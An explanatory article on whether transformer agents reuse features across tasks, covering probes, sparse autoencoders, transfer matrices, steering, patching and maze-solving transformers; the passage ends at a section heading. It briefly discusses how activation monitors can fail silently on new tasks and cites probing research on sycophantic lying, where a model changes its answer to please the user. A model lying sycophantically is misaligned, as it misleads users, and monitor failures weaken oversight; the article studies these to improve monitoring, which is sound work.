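# Are features in multi-task and goal-conditioned transformer agents shared across tasks or specific to each task?

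## What does it mean for an agent's features to be shared across tasks?

A transformer agent is a neural network that receives observations, past actions and often a goal, and outputs the next action or the next step of a path. It uses the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and processes actions much as a language model processes words. Many transformer agents are multi-task, meaning that a single set of weights works across thousands of room layouts, targets or instructions. An agent is goal-conditioned if its input includes the goal. A task here is one combination of a layout, a goal or instruction, and a set of rules.

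A network can succeed at many tasks in different ways. It may compute a few general properties of the situation, such as the agent's position and the location of the walls, and use them in every task. Or it may store separate behaviour for each training task. Two networks that differ in this way can still choose identical actions, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability study internal computations as well as behaviour.

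### From an instruction to an action

Much of the research uses gridworlds, which are simulated grids of square cells. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues presented one in *BabyAI* (2018). A BabyAI agent moves among balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours, and follows instructions in a small artificial subset of English. The grammar of this subset allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different instructions. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door) and done. By default it sees only the 7×7 block of cells in front of it. Three integers describe each cell, giving the type of object, its colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The 19 levels range from reaching the only object in an empty room to carrying out multi-part instructions in a 3×3 maze of rooms. Each level is a distribution of missions, and a mission pairs an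 instruction with a starting state.

The first BabyAI agents were recurrent networks, but Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*. One of its missions is "go to the grey key". The room is 8×8 cells including its walls and holds eight objects, and this agent receives the whole grid.

The network takes a sequence of tokens, each represented as a vector of 768 numbers. The instruction comes first, with each word's vector looked up in a learned table. The starting state comes next, as a single vector that a small convolutional network computes from the type and colour of every cell in the room. A marker then opens the action sequence, after which states and actions alternate. Six transformer layers process the sequence, and the vector at the latest action token yields a probability for each possible next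 action. Training adjusts the weights to maximise log P(aₜ | g, sₜ, hₜ₋₁), where aₜ is the correct action at step t, g the instruction, sₜ the current state and hₜ₋₁ the earlier states and actions. The correct actions came from a million successful runs by a hand-written bot.

Suppose the agent faces up and the grey key lies two cells to its left. The right action is "turn left". To choose correctly in general, the network has to compute which object is the target, where that object lies relative to the agent, which way the agent faces and whether anything blocks the path. If the target were a red ball in the same place, only the identity of the target would change, so the other three are natural candidates for sharing.

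### Features and the tools for finding them

At each token position the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. A layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both read the stream and add their output to it, so the vector after layer ℓ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out as

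h_ℓ = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), for k from 1 to ℓ,

where h₀ is the vector that entered at the bottom and the other terms are the contributions of each layer. Because everything passes through this sum, a property that one layer writes is available to every later layer, whatever the task.

A feature is a property of the input or situation, such as "the target is to the left", that the network represents in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the activation must both predict the property and causally affect behaviour connected with it. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for a direction, a vector in activation space along which the network represents the feature's value. Even when they find one, the network may also represent the same property elsewhere.

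A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to read a property from a network's activations. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

Probes also find only features that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, wide network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct each activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, with one direction per feature. The contents of the dictionary depend on the SAE's training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite language-model SAEs trained on general text that lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had one. A feature that seems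 absent in some task may therefore be present in the agent but missing from the SAE's dictionary.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation, feature or weight and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. For example, they could copy activations from a run where the key is on the right into a run where it is on the left, and check whether the agent now turns right. They can also test many parts of the network this way to search for a circuit, which is the set of attention heads, neurons and connections that together carry out one computation.

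### What can vary between tasks

"Shared across tasks" is a vague description unless we also say how the tasks differ. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats a collection of tasks as one environment plus a context, which is a seed or list of parameters that stays fixed during an episode. The context can change the starting state, the observations, the reward and the dynamics (how the world responds to an action). In the survey's driving example, a new city changes the starting state, weather changes what the car's sensors register, a new destination changes the reward, and a different road surface changes the dynamics. For gridworld agents, a slightly different division is more useful.

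- The layout can vary: the positions of the walls, the objects and the agent. Two missions that both ask for the grey key, in differently arranged rooms, differ in layout alone.
- The appearance of observations can vary while the world stays the same. A room may reach the network as a table of symbols or as a picture, in one colour scheme or another, and the correct route does not change.
- The goal or instruction can vary within a single room, as when "go to the red ball" replaces "go to the grey key".
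- The kind of task can vary. "Put the key next to the ball" asks for other actions than "go to the key" and has another test of success. New rules for how the world responds also belong here.

An agent could represent walls the same way in every layout of symbolic rooms but use a separate representation for pictures. It could also keep a single representation of its own position while storing unrelated behaviour for "go to" and "put next to". Sharing across layouts is therefore no evidence of sharing across goals, and each of the other combinations has to be tested separately.

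Many benchmarks make this hard to determine because a random seed generates each level and changes several things at once. Kirk and colleagues argue that purely random generation limits the precision of research and recommend environments that combine random generation with factors an experimenter can control one by one.

### Four strengths of sharing

Take an agent with two tasks, "go to the key" and "pick up the key", and one property: whether a wall stands directly ahead.

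The weakest claim is that the same information can be read out in both tasks. This holds if one probe trained on activations from the first task and another trained on activations from the second both succeed. But the two probes may rely on quite different directions, in which case the network represents the wall differently in each task.

A stronger claim is that the information lies along the same direction in both tasks. If so, a probe trained only on "go to" missions also detects the wall correctly in "pick up" missions, a result known as cross-task probe transfer. The direction may still have no effect on the agent's actions in the second task. The network might represent the wall there only as a by-product and choose its action from another cue, such as whether its last step forward failed.

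A still stronger claim is that changing the feature has the same effect on action in both tasks. If a researcher pushes the activations towards "wall ahead" and the agent turns aside in both tasks, the feature plays the same causal role in both. The agent may still compute the feature differently in each task. In one task, some attention heads may detect the wall from the current observation, while in the other, different heads compute its position from the history of moves, and both groups write their result along the same direction. Disabling the first group would then impair the agent only in the first task.

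The strongest claim is that the same circuit computes and uses the feature across tasks, but this claim is weaker when the circuit's components are large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits of different tasks overlapped heavily, and disabling another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as disabling its own. When the components were individual MLP neurons, only the circuits of closely related tasks overlapped, and performance fell far more when a task's own circuit was disabled. The overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits, so a result from a single method is uncertain. At the coarser level, the circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while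 the circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

A feature is fully shared if the same direction represents it in several tasks and has the same causal effect in each. A feature is task-specific if it is present, or has its causal effect, in only one or a few tasks. Much of the published evidence supports only the first or second strength of sharing.

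### A table or a rule

The alternative to general features is lookup behaviour, in which the agent recalls actions stored for familiar situations instead of computing them.

Take an open 5×5 grid, with an agent that can step up, down, left or right and a goal in some other cell. There are 25 positions for the agent and 24 remaining cells for the goal, so a complete table of correct moves has 25 × 24 = 600 entries. The correct move, though, depends only on the displacement from agent to goal. Horizontal displacement runs from −4 to 4, and so does vertical, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 combinations, or 80 without the case in which the agent has already arrived. A rule on displacement thus has 80 cases where the table has 600. A rule that always closes the horizontal gap first can shrink to four: goal to the right, goal to the left, goal straight above, goal straight below. (In BabyAI the agent's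 heading matters too, which multiplies both 600 and 80 by four.)

Using displacements helps with pairs that were not in the training data. If training uses a random half of the 600 pairs, a pure table has no entry for the other 300. The same half contains, on average, about 74 of the 80 displacements, which covers roughly 95% of the pairs left out. The failures are mostly large displacements, because few pairs share them. The displacement "one cell right" occurs in 20 pairs, while the jump from one corner to the opposite corner occurs in only one.

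With 1,000 different walled layouts, a full table needs up to 600,000 entries, and the displacement rule is no longer enough. If the goal is two cells to the right, the correct first move may be "right" in one layout and "up" in another, where a wall blocks the way. The network needs a map of the walls and a method for finding a path around them. A 5×5 grid has 40 boundaries between neighbouring cells, so 1,000 maps contain 40,000 facts of the form "wall" or "no wall", and one path-finding method could work for all of them. If the layout is part of the input, as it is in BabyAI, the network doesn't need to store any map.

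These figures show what would be efficient, but training may produce something else, since a large transformer may have ample room for a table. Yun and colleagues note that their own agent could follow instructions either by memorising action sequences from training or by building and updating an internal picture of the room. They also feared that a million training runs might cover a significant fraction of the situations possible in their simpler level. They therefore kept 3 of the 18 combinations of colour and object out of training, and kept 12 others out of one quarter of the room, so that some test missions would be new.

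An agent can also have a mixture of shared and task-specific features, and this is perhaps likely, because training rewards the correct next action without directly constraining how the network computes it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so early layers can write a map of the room that all tasks share, and later layers can apply separate rules to it for "go to", "pick up" and "put next to". A network could also memorise moves for layouts that were common in training and use a general method for the rest. Or it might memorise a map of each layout but use the same path-finding method on all of them. Describing a whole agent's features as shared or task-specific can therefore be misleading, even when the description would be accurate for a particular feature and a particular kind of variation.

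### What depends on the answer

Researchers usually develop explanations and monitors on one task, or a narrow family of tasks, and want to rely on them elsewhere. A monitor checks a network's activations for signs of trouble during use. Suppose one is trained on "go to" missions to read the agent's current target from its activations. If the agent represents the target along a different direction in "put next to" missions, the monitor may keep reporting targets with full confidence but be wrong. If the direction is the same but does not affect the agent's actions in those missions, the reports may be correct but of little help in predicting what the agent will do next. Sharkey and colleagues therefore call for testing probes on data that differ from the training data in ways relevant to the task.

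Controlling an agent raises the same difficulty. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention on a mechanism may work in one setting and fail in another, even when researchers have identified the mechanism correctly. If features were task-specific, developers would have to repeat the analysis for each task and would have no reliable monitor for tasks nobody had examined. Shared features would spare them much of that work, but an edit meant for one task could change behaviour in all the others.

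## How can sharing be tested?

Researchers can test for sharing by reading a network's activations or by changing them. Reading takes less work, and most studies start with it, but only changing the activations can show whether a feature has the same effect on action in different tasks.

### The probe transfer matrix

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent represents the direction of its target (ahead, behind, left or right) in the same way across several tasks. For each task, the researcher records activations from one layer, labels each with the true direction and trains a linear probe to predict the direction from the activations. Testing every probe on every task gives a square table, the probe transfer matrix. Its entry A(i,j) is the accuracy on task j of a probe trained on task i. The diagonal entries measure each probe's accuracy on its own task, and the others measure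 cross-task probe transfer.

Neuroscientists use the same test on brain recordings and call the result cross-condition generalisation performance. For example, *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023) trained a linear decoder to distinguish high-value from low-value options shown on the left, then tested it on options shown on the right.

Raw accuracies are hard to compare, because they depend on the number of possible answers and on how readable the property is in the target task. A normalised score corrects for both. It is a convention adopted here, not an established measure:

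S(i,j) = (A(i,j) − chance) / (A(j,j) − chance)

A score of 0 means nothing transfers, and a score of 1 means the probe from task i does as well on task j as task j's own probe. In an invented example with four equally common directions, chance is 0.25. If task j's own probe reaches 0.95 and the probe from task i reaches 0.60, the score is (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.50.

That average can result from different patterns of error. The foreign probe may be somewhat unreliable for all four directions, or it may keep its full accuracy of 0.95 when the target is to the left or right and drop to 0.25 when the target is ahead or behind, which also averages 0.60. In the second case, the agent may share one axis of its map across tasks but not the other. Checking the errors for each direction separately would distinguish the two cases.

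In studies of language models, the score can range widely. These studies usually probe for whether a statement is true and measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, and they were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which is a normalised score of about −1. Unlike a score of 0, a score of −1 means that the property is readable along the probe's direction, but with its sign reversed. Probes from the middle layers transferred well, so a transfer matrix from a single layer can be misleading.

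Scores can also exceed 1. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on a set of exam questions than probes trained on those questions. The questions were probably poor training data, which lowered the denominator.

### Why a joint probe can succeed where transfer fails

A single probe trained on all the tasks together can reach 0.93 on each task, even in a network where the transfer score is 0.50.

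One possible cause is an offset. Suppose the network represents "wall ahead" along the same direction in two tasks, with +1 for a wall and −1 for a free path, but every activation in "pick up" missions is shifted by +3 along that direction. The values in those missions are then 4 for a wall and 2 for a free path. A probe trained on "go to" missions has its threshold at 0, so it classifies both as walls. A joint probe can use another direction to identify the task and subtract the 3.

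Correlated cues can also cause the mismatch. Let two numbers describe each activation. The first is +1 for a wall and −1 for a free path in both tasks. The second represents something else, such as how close the target is, which happens to go along with walls in "go to" missions and against them in "pick up" missions:

- in "go to" missions, a wall gives (1, 1) and a free path gives (−1, −1);
- in "pick up" missions, a wall gives (1, −2) and a free path gives (−1, 2).

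A simple probe uses the difference between the two class averages as its weights. Training it on "go to" gives weights proportional to (1, 1), so for a wall in "pick up" it computes 1 − 2 = −1, which is wrong. Training it on "pick up" gives weights proportional to (1, −2), and it is wrong on every "go to" mission. Training it on both tasks gives weights proportional to (1, −½), and it is right every time. The network had a shared wall feature, but each single-task probe mixed it with a cue that was useful only in the task it was trained on.

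In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect truth in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical or fictional, worked well on the others. They mostly failed on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and on a dataset in which the user expects false statements. A probe trained on that dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance. But a single probe trained on all of this data did well on all of it, and Ying and colleagues concluded that a general truth direction exists.

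A joint probe is not enough to support this conclusion. Suppose the network has no common wall feature. Instead, the first number encodes "wall ahead" in "go to" missions and stays at 0 in "pick up" missions, while the second encodes it in "pick up" missions and stays at 0 in "go to" missions. A probe with weights (1, 1) is then right in both tasks because it adds two unrelated features. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found evidence of such a sum. They trained probes to predict whether a language model's own answers were correct on seven question sets. A probe trained on all seven sets performed about as well as the sum of seven probes, each trained on one set.

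A researcher can distinguish a common feature from a sum of task-specific ones by leaving one task out of the probe's training data. For example, they could train a probe on "go to", "pick up" and "open" missions and test it on "put next to". The probe should still work there if it found a common direction, but not if it found a sum of three task-specific directions. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six question sets and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. The two papers don't strictly conflict, since whether a model's own answer is correct is a different property from whether a statement is true, but leaving a task out is the more informative test.

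Ying and colleagues also used a method that can find both general and domain-specific directions in the same network. They trained a probe on all domains together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 across the domains. After removing the general directions, they trained a separate probe on each domain. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but near chance in the others. So finding a shared "wall ahead" direction in an agent wouldn't rule out other wall features that are specific to one task.

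### Controls

A probe can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with what the agent learned, so the most important control is an untrained network with the same architecture. Random weights already mix the input into many different combinations, and a linear probe can often find one that tracks the property. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) includes a simulation in which a probe could recover two hidden variables almost perfectly from a random network once the network was about 100 units wide.

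The researchers then tested DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, on scenes of people and animals, each drawn in two visual styles. They subtracted each style's mean activation and used probes to predict the figures' positions. Within a style, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 for the trained network and 0.51 for an untrained copy. Across styles, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.23. If we use these correlations in the normalised score, with 0 as chance, the trained network scores 0.71 and the untrained copy 0.45. A score of 0.50 from an agent is therefore weak evidence of learned sharing unless an untrained copy of that agent scores much lower.

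Kutluozen and colleagues call the contribution of training style-invariant because the gap between the trained and untrained networks was as large across styles as within them. But the trained network's own correlation was more than a quarter lower across styles than within them, so part of what its probes used was specific to one style.

A probe on the raw input is a second baseline. A symbolic gridworld gives the network the position of every wall, so a probe that decodes wall positions from the activations may show only that the network preserved its input. A better property to test is whether the target lies to the left, because this depends on both the instruction and the room, and a linear probe on the raw input generally can't combine them.

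Probes can also memorise their training examples. A linear probe on activations of 768 numbers can fit almost any labels on up to 769 examples, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that the high dimensionality of activations makes spurious correlations a considerable risk. In gridworlds, the probe may simply recognise the layout. If the target is usually to the left in layout 17, a probe can learn "layout 17 means left". To test for this, the researcher gives each layout a random label, applies it to every frame from that layout, and retrains the probe. If the probe still beats chance on test frames, it must be recognising layouts that appear in both the training and the test data. The researcher can rule this out by testing only on layouts that were not in the training data. Splitting the data by frame is not enough, because neighbouring frames from one episode are nearly identical.

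Subtracting each task's mean activation removes offsets such as the 3 units in the "pick up" example. If transfer is poor before the subtraction and good after it, the tasks share a direction but differ in their baseline. Both results are worth reporting, because the result after subtraction is better evidence about the representation, while the result before it is closer to what a monitor would achieve on a task with no recorded activations.

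Subtracting each task's mean can itself cause errors if the classes are not equally common. Suppose an activation is +1 when a wall is ahead and −1 when the path is free, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both cases are equally common, a threshold at 0 gives an error rate of 2.3%. If a wall is ahead in 80% of the samples from another task, that task's mean is 0.6, and subtracting it moves the two values to 0.4 and −1.6. The error rate at the same threshold rises to about 17%, although the representation is identical. Unequal frequencies also raise the accuracy a probe can reach without using the activations. If the target is to the left 60% of the time, a probe that always answers "left" has an accuracy of 0.60, the same as the cross-task probe in the first example. Researchers should therefore match class frequencies across tasks before comparing them.

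These controls assume a linear probe. A nonlinear probe gives weaker evidence of a common direction because it can compute the feature itself. It might compute "target to the left" from separate representations of the target and the agent, even if the network never combines them. A nonlinear joint probe could also identify the task and apply a different rule to each one. The extra flexibility may not help with new tasks either. Azizian and colleagues found that a mixture of 16 small nonlinear networks, with a learned gate that chose among them, did no better on a left-out question set than a linear probe trained on the same data. But features may still be shared when a linear probe fails. A network may represent position along a curve, and Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their linear measures would give such a representation a low score.

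### Comparing directions

Researchers can also compare a feature's directions in two tasks without testing one task's probe on the other. For "wall ahead", they can take the average activation with a wall ahead and subtract the average without one, separately in each task, then compute the cosine of the angle between the two difference vectors. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

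Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived how this cosine relates to probe transfer. They assume that the probe's direction is the difference vector from task A, that the researcher has centred task B's activations midway between its two class averages, and that the probe's outputs there follow a roughly normal distribution. The error rate in task B is then approximately

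Φ(−α · ‖u_B‖ / 2σ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α the cosine, ‖u_B‖ the length of task B's difference vector and σ_B the spread of B's activations along the probe's direction. If ‖u_B‖ / 2σ_B is 2, the error is 2.3% for a cosine of 1, 16% for a cosine of 0.5 and 50% for a cosine of 0. But if the property is twice as distinct, so that the ratio is 4, a cosine of 0.5 gives an error of only 2.3%. Directions 60° apart can thus produce nearly perfect transfer. Good transfer shows that two directions overlap enough to be useful, not that they are identical.

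In a high-dimensional space, a moderate cosine can be far above chance, so it would also be a mistake to read one as evidence of separate features. Azizian and colleagues describe most of their probe directions as nearly orthogonal because their cosines were below 0.5. But their activations had 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be much larger than expected by chance, though the directions would still be far from identical.

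The plain cosine has another weakness, which is that it counts every dimension equally, including those that hardly vary. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the second dimension has a standard deviation of only 0.01 while the first has one of 1. The cosine is −0.8, yet the two probes agree on nearly every example. Ying and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the dimensions by their covariance Σ in the test data:

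cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

The formula gives 0.998 in the two-dimensional example. In their experiments it explained 98% of the variation in cross-domain performance, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The 98% figure is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. It also requires a probe trained on the target task, so it helps to explain transfer but still needs labelled data.

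The alignment of directions varies through the network. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the representation of context became stronger and more regular in higher layers. Yang and colleagues proved that, in a class of simple networks, alignment is weaker after a nonlinearity than just before it, and they found signs of the same effect in DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. Two studies of the same agent could therefore disagree just because they recorded at different points in the network.

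### Sparse features and whole representations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so a researcher can record how often each of its features is active in each task. If r_t is a feature's activity rate in task t and p_t is r_t divided by the sum of the feature's rates across all tasks, then 1 / Σ p_t² gives the feature's effective number of tasks. This number is 4 for a feature active on 10% of steps in each of four tasks, and about 1.2 for a feature active on 37% of steps in one task and 1% in each of the other three. Researchers have used more elaborate rules based on such measurements to label the features of robot policies as general or memorised.

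A feature may be active in only one task because the property it represents occurs only there. For example, a feature for "carrying an object" may be active only in "put next to" missions because the agent never carries anything in the others. Comparing a feature's activity across tasks is therefore fair only in situations where the property occurs. Activity in every task is also ambiguous, because the feature may affect the agent's actions in just one of them. The SAE may also split a single direction in the network into several dictionary entries, one for each task, which would make a shared feature look like several task-specific ones.

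Other measures compare whole representations. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the directions that account for most of the variation in each of two sets of activations, then finds linear transformations that make the two sets correlate as strongly as possible. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar pairs of inputs are within each set, then compares these similarities across the two sets.

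These measures can be insensitive to what a network has learned. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three simple tasks, using four architectures and two activation functions. All the networks had low error, but SVCCA grouped them by architecture and activation function. On one task, adding up one noisy signal while ignoring another, trained networks could look more like untrained networks than like trained ones with a different activation function.

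The same networks looked much more alike when the researchers compared their fixed points, the states in which a recurrent network stays if its input doesn't change. In a task that required remembering three binary signals, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signals. So the basic method of computation depended mostly on the task, even though the geometry depended on the architecture.

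A similarity measure can also miss a shared computation. In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on parts of a compound task before training them on the whole task, which requires waiting and then choosing the weaker of two signals. Earlier work implied that the more parts a network had trained on, the more it should resemble a network trained freely on the whole task. CKA and another geometric measure did not show this order, but a measure that compares how activations change over time did.

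Both studies used recurrent networks, and their tools do not carry over directly to transformers, which have no single state that one fixed rule keeps updating. Their warning still applies, because comparing one transformer's activations in two tasks means comparing outputs of the same architecture, which could make the representations look alike even before training. The comparison therefore needs an untrained copy as a baseline and matched situations, such as the same room with two different instructions.

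Even with these precautions, a high overall similarity may have little to do with the feature of interest. In DINOv3, Kutluozen and colleagues could predict figures' positions well (R² = 0.88) from the network's summary vector for each image, but the positions accounted for only 18% of that vector's variance. A similarity score for the whole vector would mostly reflect the remaining variance. SVCCA can also give a high score when no single probe works for both sets of activations, because it allows any linear transformation between them. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) notes that, in brain recordings, a transformation between two representations need not preserve the directions that a decoder uses.

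### Steering, patching and ablation

In cross-task steering, the researcher learns a direction d on task A and adds it to the activations while the agent performs task B:

h → h + c·d,

where c sets the strength. If d means "target to the left" in "go to" missions, adding it in a "pick up" mission should make the agent more likely to turn left. The useful comparison is with a direction learned on task B itself and with a random direction of the same length. If A's direction works about as well as B's, and the random one does nothing, the feature has the same causal role in both tasks. If A's direction fails, the strength or the layer may be wrong, so the researcher has to show that B's own direction works under the same conditions.

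Steering can contradict the results from probes. Ying and colleagues steered the smaller model Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the difference in log probability between the correct answer and an incorrect one. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction also contained information about sycophancy, which was irrelevant to factual questions, or that the probe had only added up specific directions and the model does not use the sum. The evidence is modest because the effects were small and steering mostly changed the model's confidence without correcting wrong answers. The experiment still shows that a direction can be readable in every domain without being useful for controlling behaviour.

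Copying an activation from one run into another, known as activation patching, keeps the values within the range that the network normally produces. For a test across tasks, a researcher could run a "go to" mission with the target on the left and a "pick up" mission with the target on the right, then copy an activation from the first run into the second. If the agent now turns left and still picks up the object, the two tasks use the copied value in the same way. If it turns left but no longer picks anything up, the patch probably carried the task's identity along with the direction of the target. To avoid this, the researcher can copy only the component along the feature's direction. With d of length 1, the new activation is

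h_B + (d·h_A − d·h_B) d,

which leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. Patches of this restricted kind have a problem of their own. Sharkey and colleagues report a dispute about whether some of them create an illusion, in which the patch changes behaviour by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

In an ablation, the researcher removes a feature, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and compares how much performance drops in each task. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of both "go to" and "pick up" missions. If removing "wall ahead" lowers success to 50% in "go to" and 52% in "pick up", both tasks depend on the feature. If success falls to 50% in one and 89% in the other, only the first does, provided that the missions in both tasks have equally many walls in the way. Missions in an open room need no wall feature. The replacement value can also distort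 the comparison. An average over all tasks may disturb a task whose activations have a different baseline, and the drop in performance would then have little to do with walls.

Ablation can also understate a feature's importance, because other components may take over its role once it is removed. Sharkey and colleagues list this "backup" behaviour among the unsolved problems of circuit research. They also cite evidence that a circuit can match a network's average behaviour on a task but predict individual cases poorly, so researchers should report the damage for each layout as well as for each task. Researchers can also ablate weights instead of activations, for instance with a mask that keeps only the weights a task needs.

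### The patterns that shared features and lookup predict

Lookup behaviour predicts different results from a shared feature on each of these tests.

| Test | Shared feature | Lookup behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on one task, tested on another in new layouts | Transfers after mean removal, far better than in an untrained network | Transfers no better than in an untrained network |
| Steering with a direction from another task | Changes actions in the expected way, about as strongly as the task's own direction | Has no effect, or changes actions unpredictably |
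| Copying a value from another task's run | The agent acts correctly on the new value | The agent acts correctly only if the new situation resembles a stored one |
| Ablation | Damages every task that needs the feature | Damages a few layouts or tasks badly and leaves the others intact |

The predictions for lookup apply only to properties that an agent must compute to plan, such as the direction of the next step around a wall. An agent that uses a lookup table still has to recognise its situation before it can recall an action, so it may well represent its own position and the goal's position in the same way in every task. A position probe that transfers perfectly across tasks is therefore compatible with lookup.

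Failure to transfer across tasks does not establish lookup either. An agent could have one general method for "go to" missions and another for "pick up" missions. Its features would be task-specific, so probes and steering directions would not transfer between the tasks. They would still work within each task in layouts the agent had never seen, whereas under lookup they would fail in those layouts too. A study therefore has to vary the layout and the task separately.

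Patching could test for a table more directly. A researcher could train an agent on only half of the 600 pairs of positions in the open 5×5 grid, run it on a familiar pair, and replace the agent's represented position to form a pair left out of training. The agent should still choose a correct move if it computes the displacement to the goal, but if it has a pure table, it should do no better than guess or should copy the move for some similar pair.

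## Does a transformer trained on many mazes reuse one set of map features?

Mazes offer a clean test of whether features are shared across layouts, because the walls can change in every episode while the task stays the same. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on mazes written as text and found that a probe could read the whole maze from one token. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found features for individual connections in the maze in similar networks, and editing those features changed the networks' routes. In both studies, the walls, start and target varied between mazes, but the network always had to write down the shortest path.

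### How the network receives a maze

Every cell of the grid has its own token, such as (2,3). The input begins with a randomly ordered list of connections, which are pairs of neighbouring cells with no wall between them. Each connection takes four tokens: one cell, a two-way arrow, the other cell and a semicolon. The start and target cells follow, then a marker that opens the path. The network then writes the path one cell at a time. The input doesn't list walls, so the network has to infer them from missing connections.

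A transformer could not realistically memorise every maze whole, because there are about 33 trillion ways to connect all the cells of a 6×6 grid without loops. The maze generator produces only some of these, but the best model of 2023 trained on 5 million mazes. A network could still memorise solutions to smaller patterns that recur in many mazes. *understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, a forum post on maze transformers, contrasts such shortcuts with search, in which the network considers possible future steps before choosing the next one. A network that contains a map of the maze could be using either method.

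### Reading the map from one token

Ivanitskiy and colleagues focused on two models. The larger, jirpy, has 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters, and was trained on mazes of various sizes with forks. It produced the exact shortest path on 82.4% of held-out 6×6 mazes. The smaller, hallway, has 6 layers and about 1.2 million parameters, and was trained on mazes without forks, so it only had to follow corridors.

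The researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream at the marker that opens the path. This marker is the same in every maze, so any information about the walls at that position must have arrived through attention. For each cell and each of its four sides, they trained a separate probe direction p, which predicts a wall if

r · p > 0.5,

where r is the activation vector at the marker. A 6×6 maze needs 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 such probes, and the researchers trained a full set at every layer.

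In the best models, the probes averaged more than 90% accuracy, and jirpy's probes were the most accurate. Their accuracy peaked at layer 2 and fell in later layers. The same was true in four of the five models that solved mazes well and had a readable map, while in the fifth, accuracy peaked at layer 3. In models that solved mazes poorly, probe accuracy often peaked later and never exceeded 80%.

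A baseline for these figures is about 65%, the accuracy of guessing "wall" at every outer side and "open" everywhere else. A 6×6 maze has 144 cell sides, and 24 of them face the outer edge, where there is always a wall. The other 120 sides form 60 boundaries between cells, and 35 of these are open in a maze that connects all 36 cells without loops. An accuracy of 80% is therefore less impressive than it seems, but one above 90% is well above the baseline.

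The probes also provide evidence of sharing. Each has only 256 weights, and the reported accuracies are averages over 15,000 mazes, far more than a probe of that size could memorise. The network must therefore represent a given connection along roughly the same direction in most of the mazes. The architecture alone doesn't explain this, because the probes became more accurate as the network trained and improved most when its maze-solving improved most.

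Hallway did not develop a clear linear map. One attention head in its layer 5 mostly attended to cells one open step away from the current cell, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this an adjacency head. Such a head could let a network follow a corridor by using the list of connections at each step, without collecting the whole maze at one token. In a poster on the study, the researchers concluded that training to solve mazes produces a map, while training to follow paths does not. However, hallway was also much smaller than jirpy and was trained to predict the entire text rather than only the path, which weakens the comparison.

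The 2023 paper left interventions to later work. Spies and colleagues report failed attempts to change these earlier models' behaviour using the probe directions. Probes could read the map in every maze, but nobody had shown that the networks used it.

### How the first layer builds a connection feature

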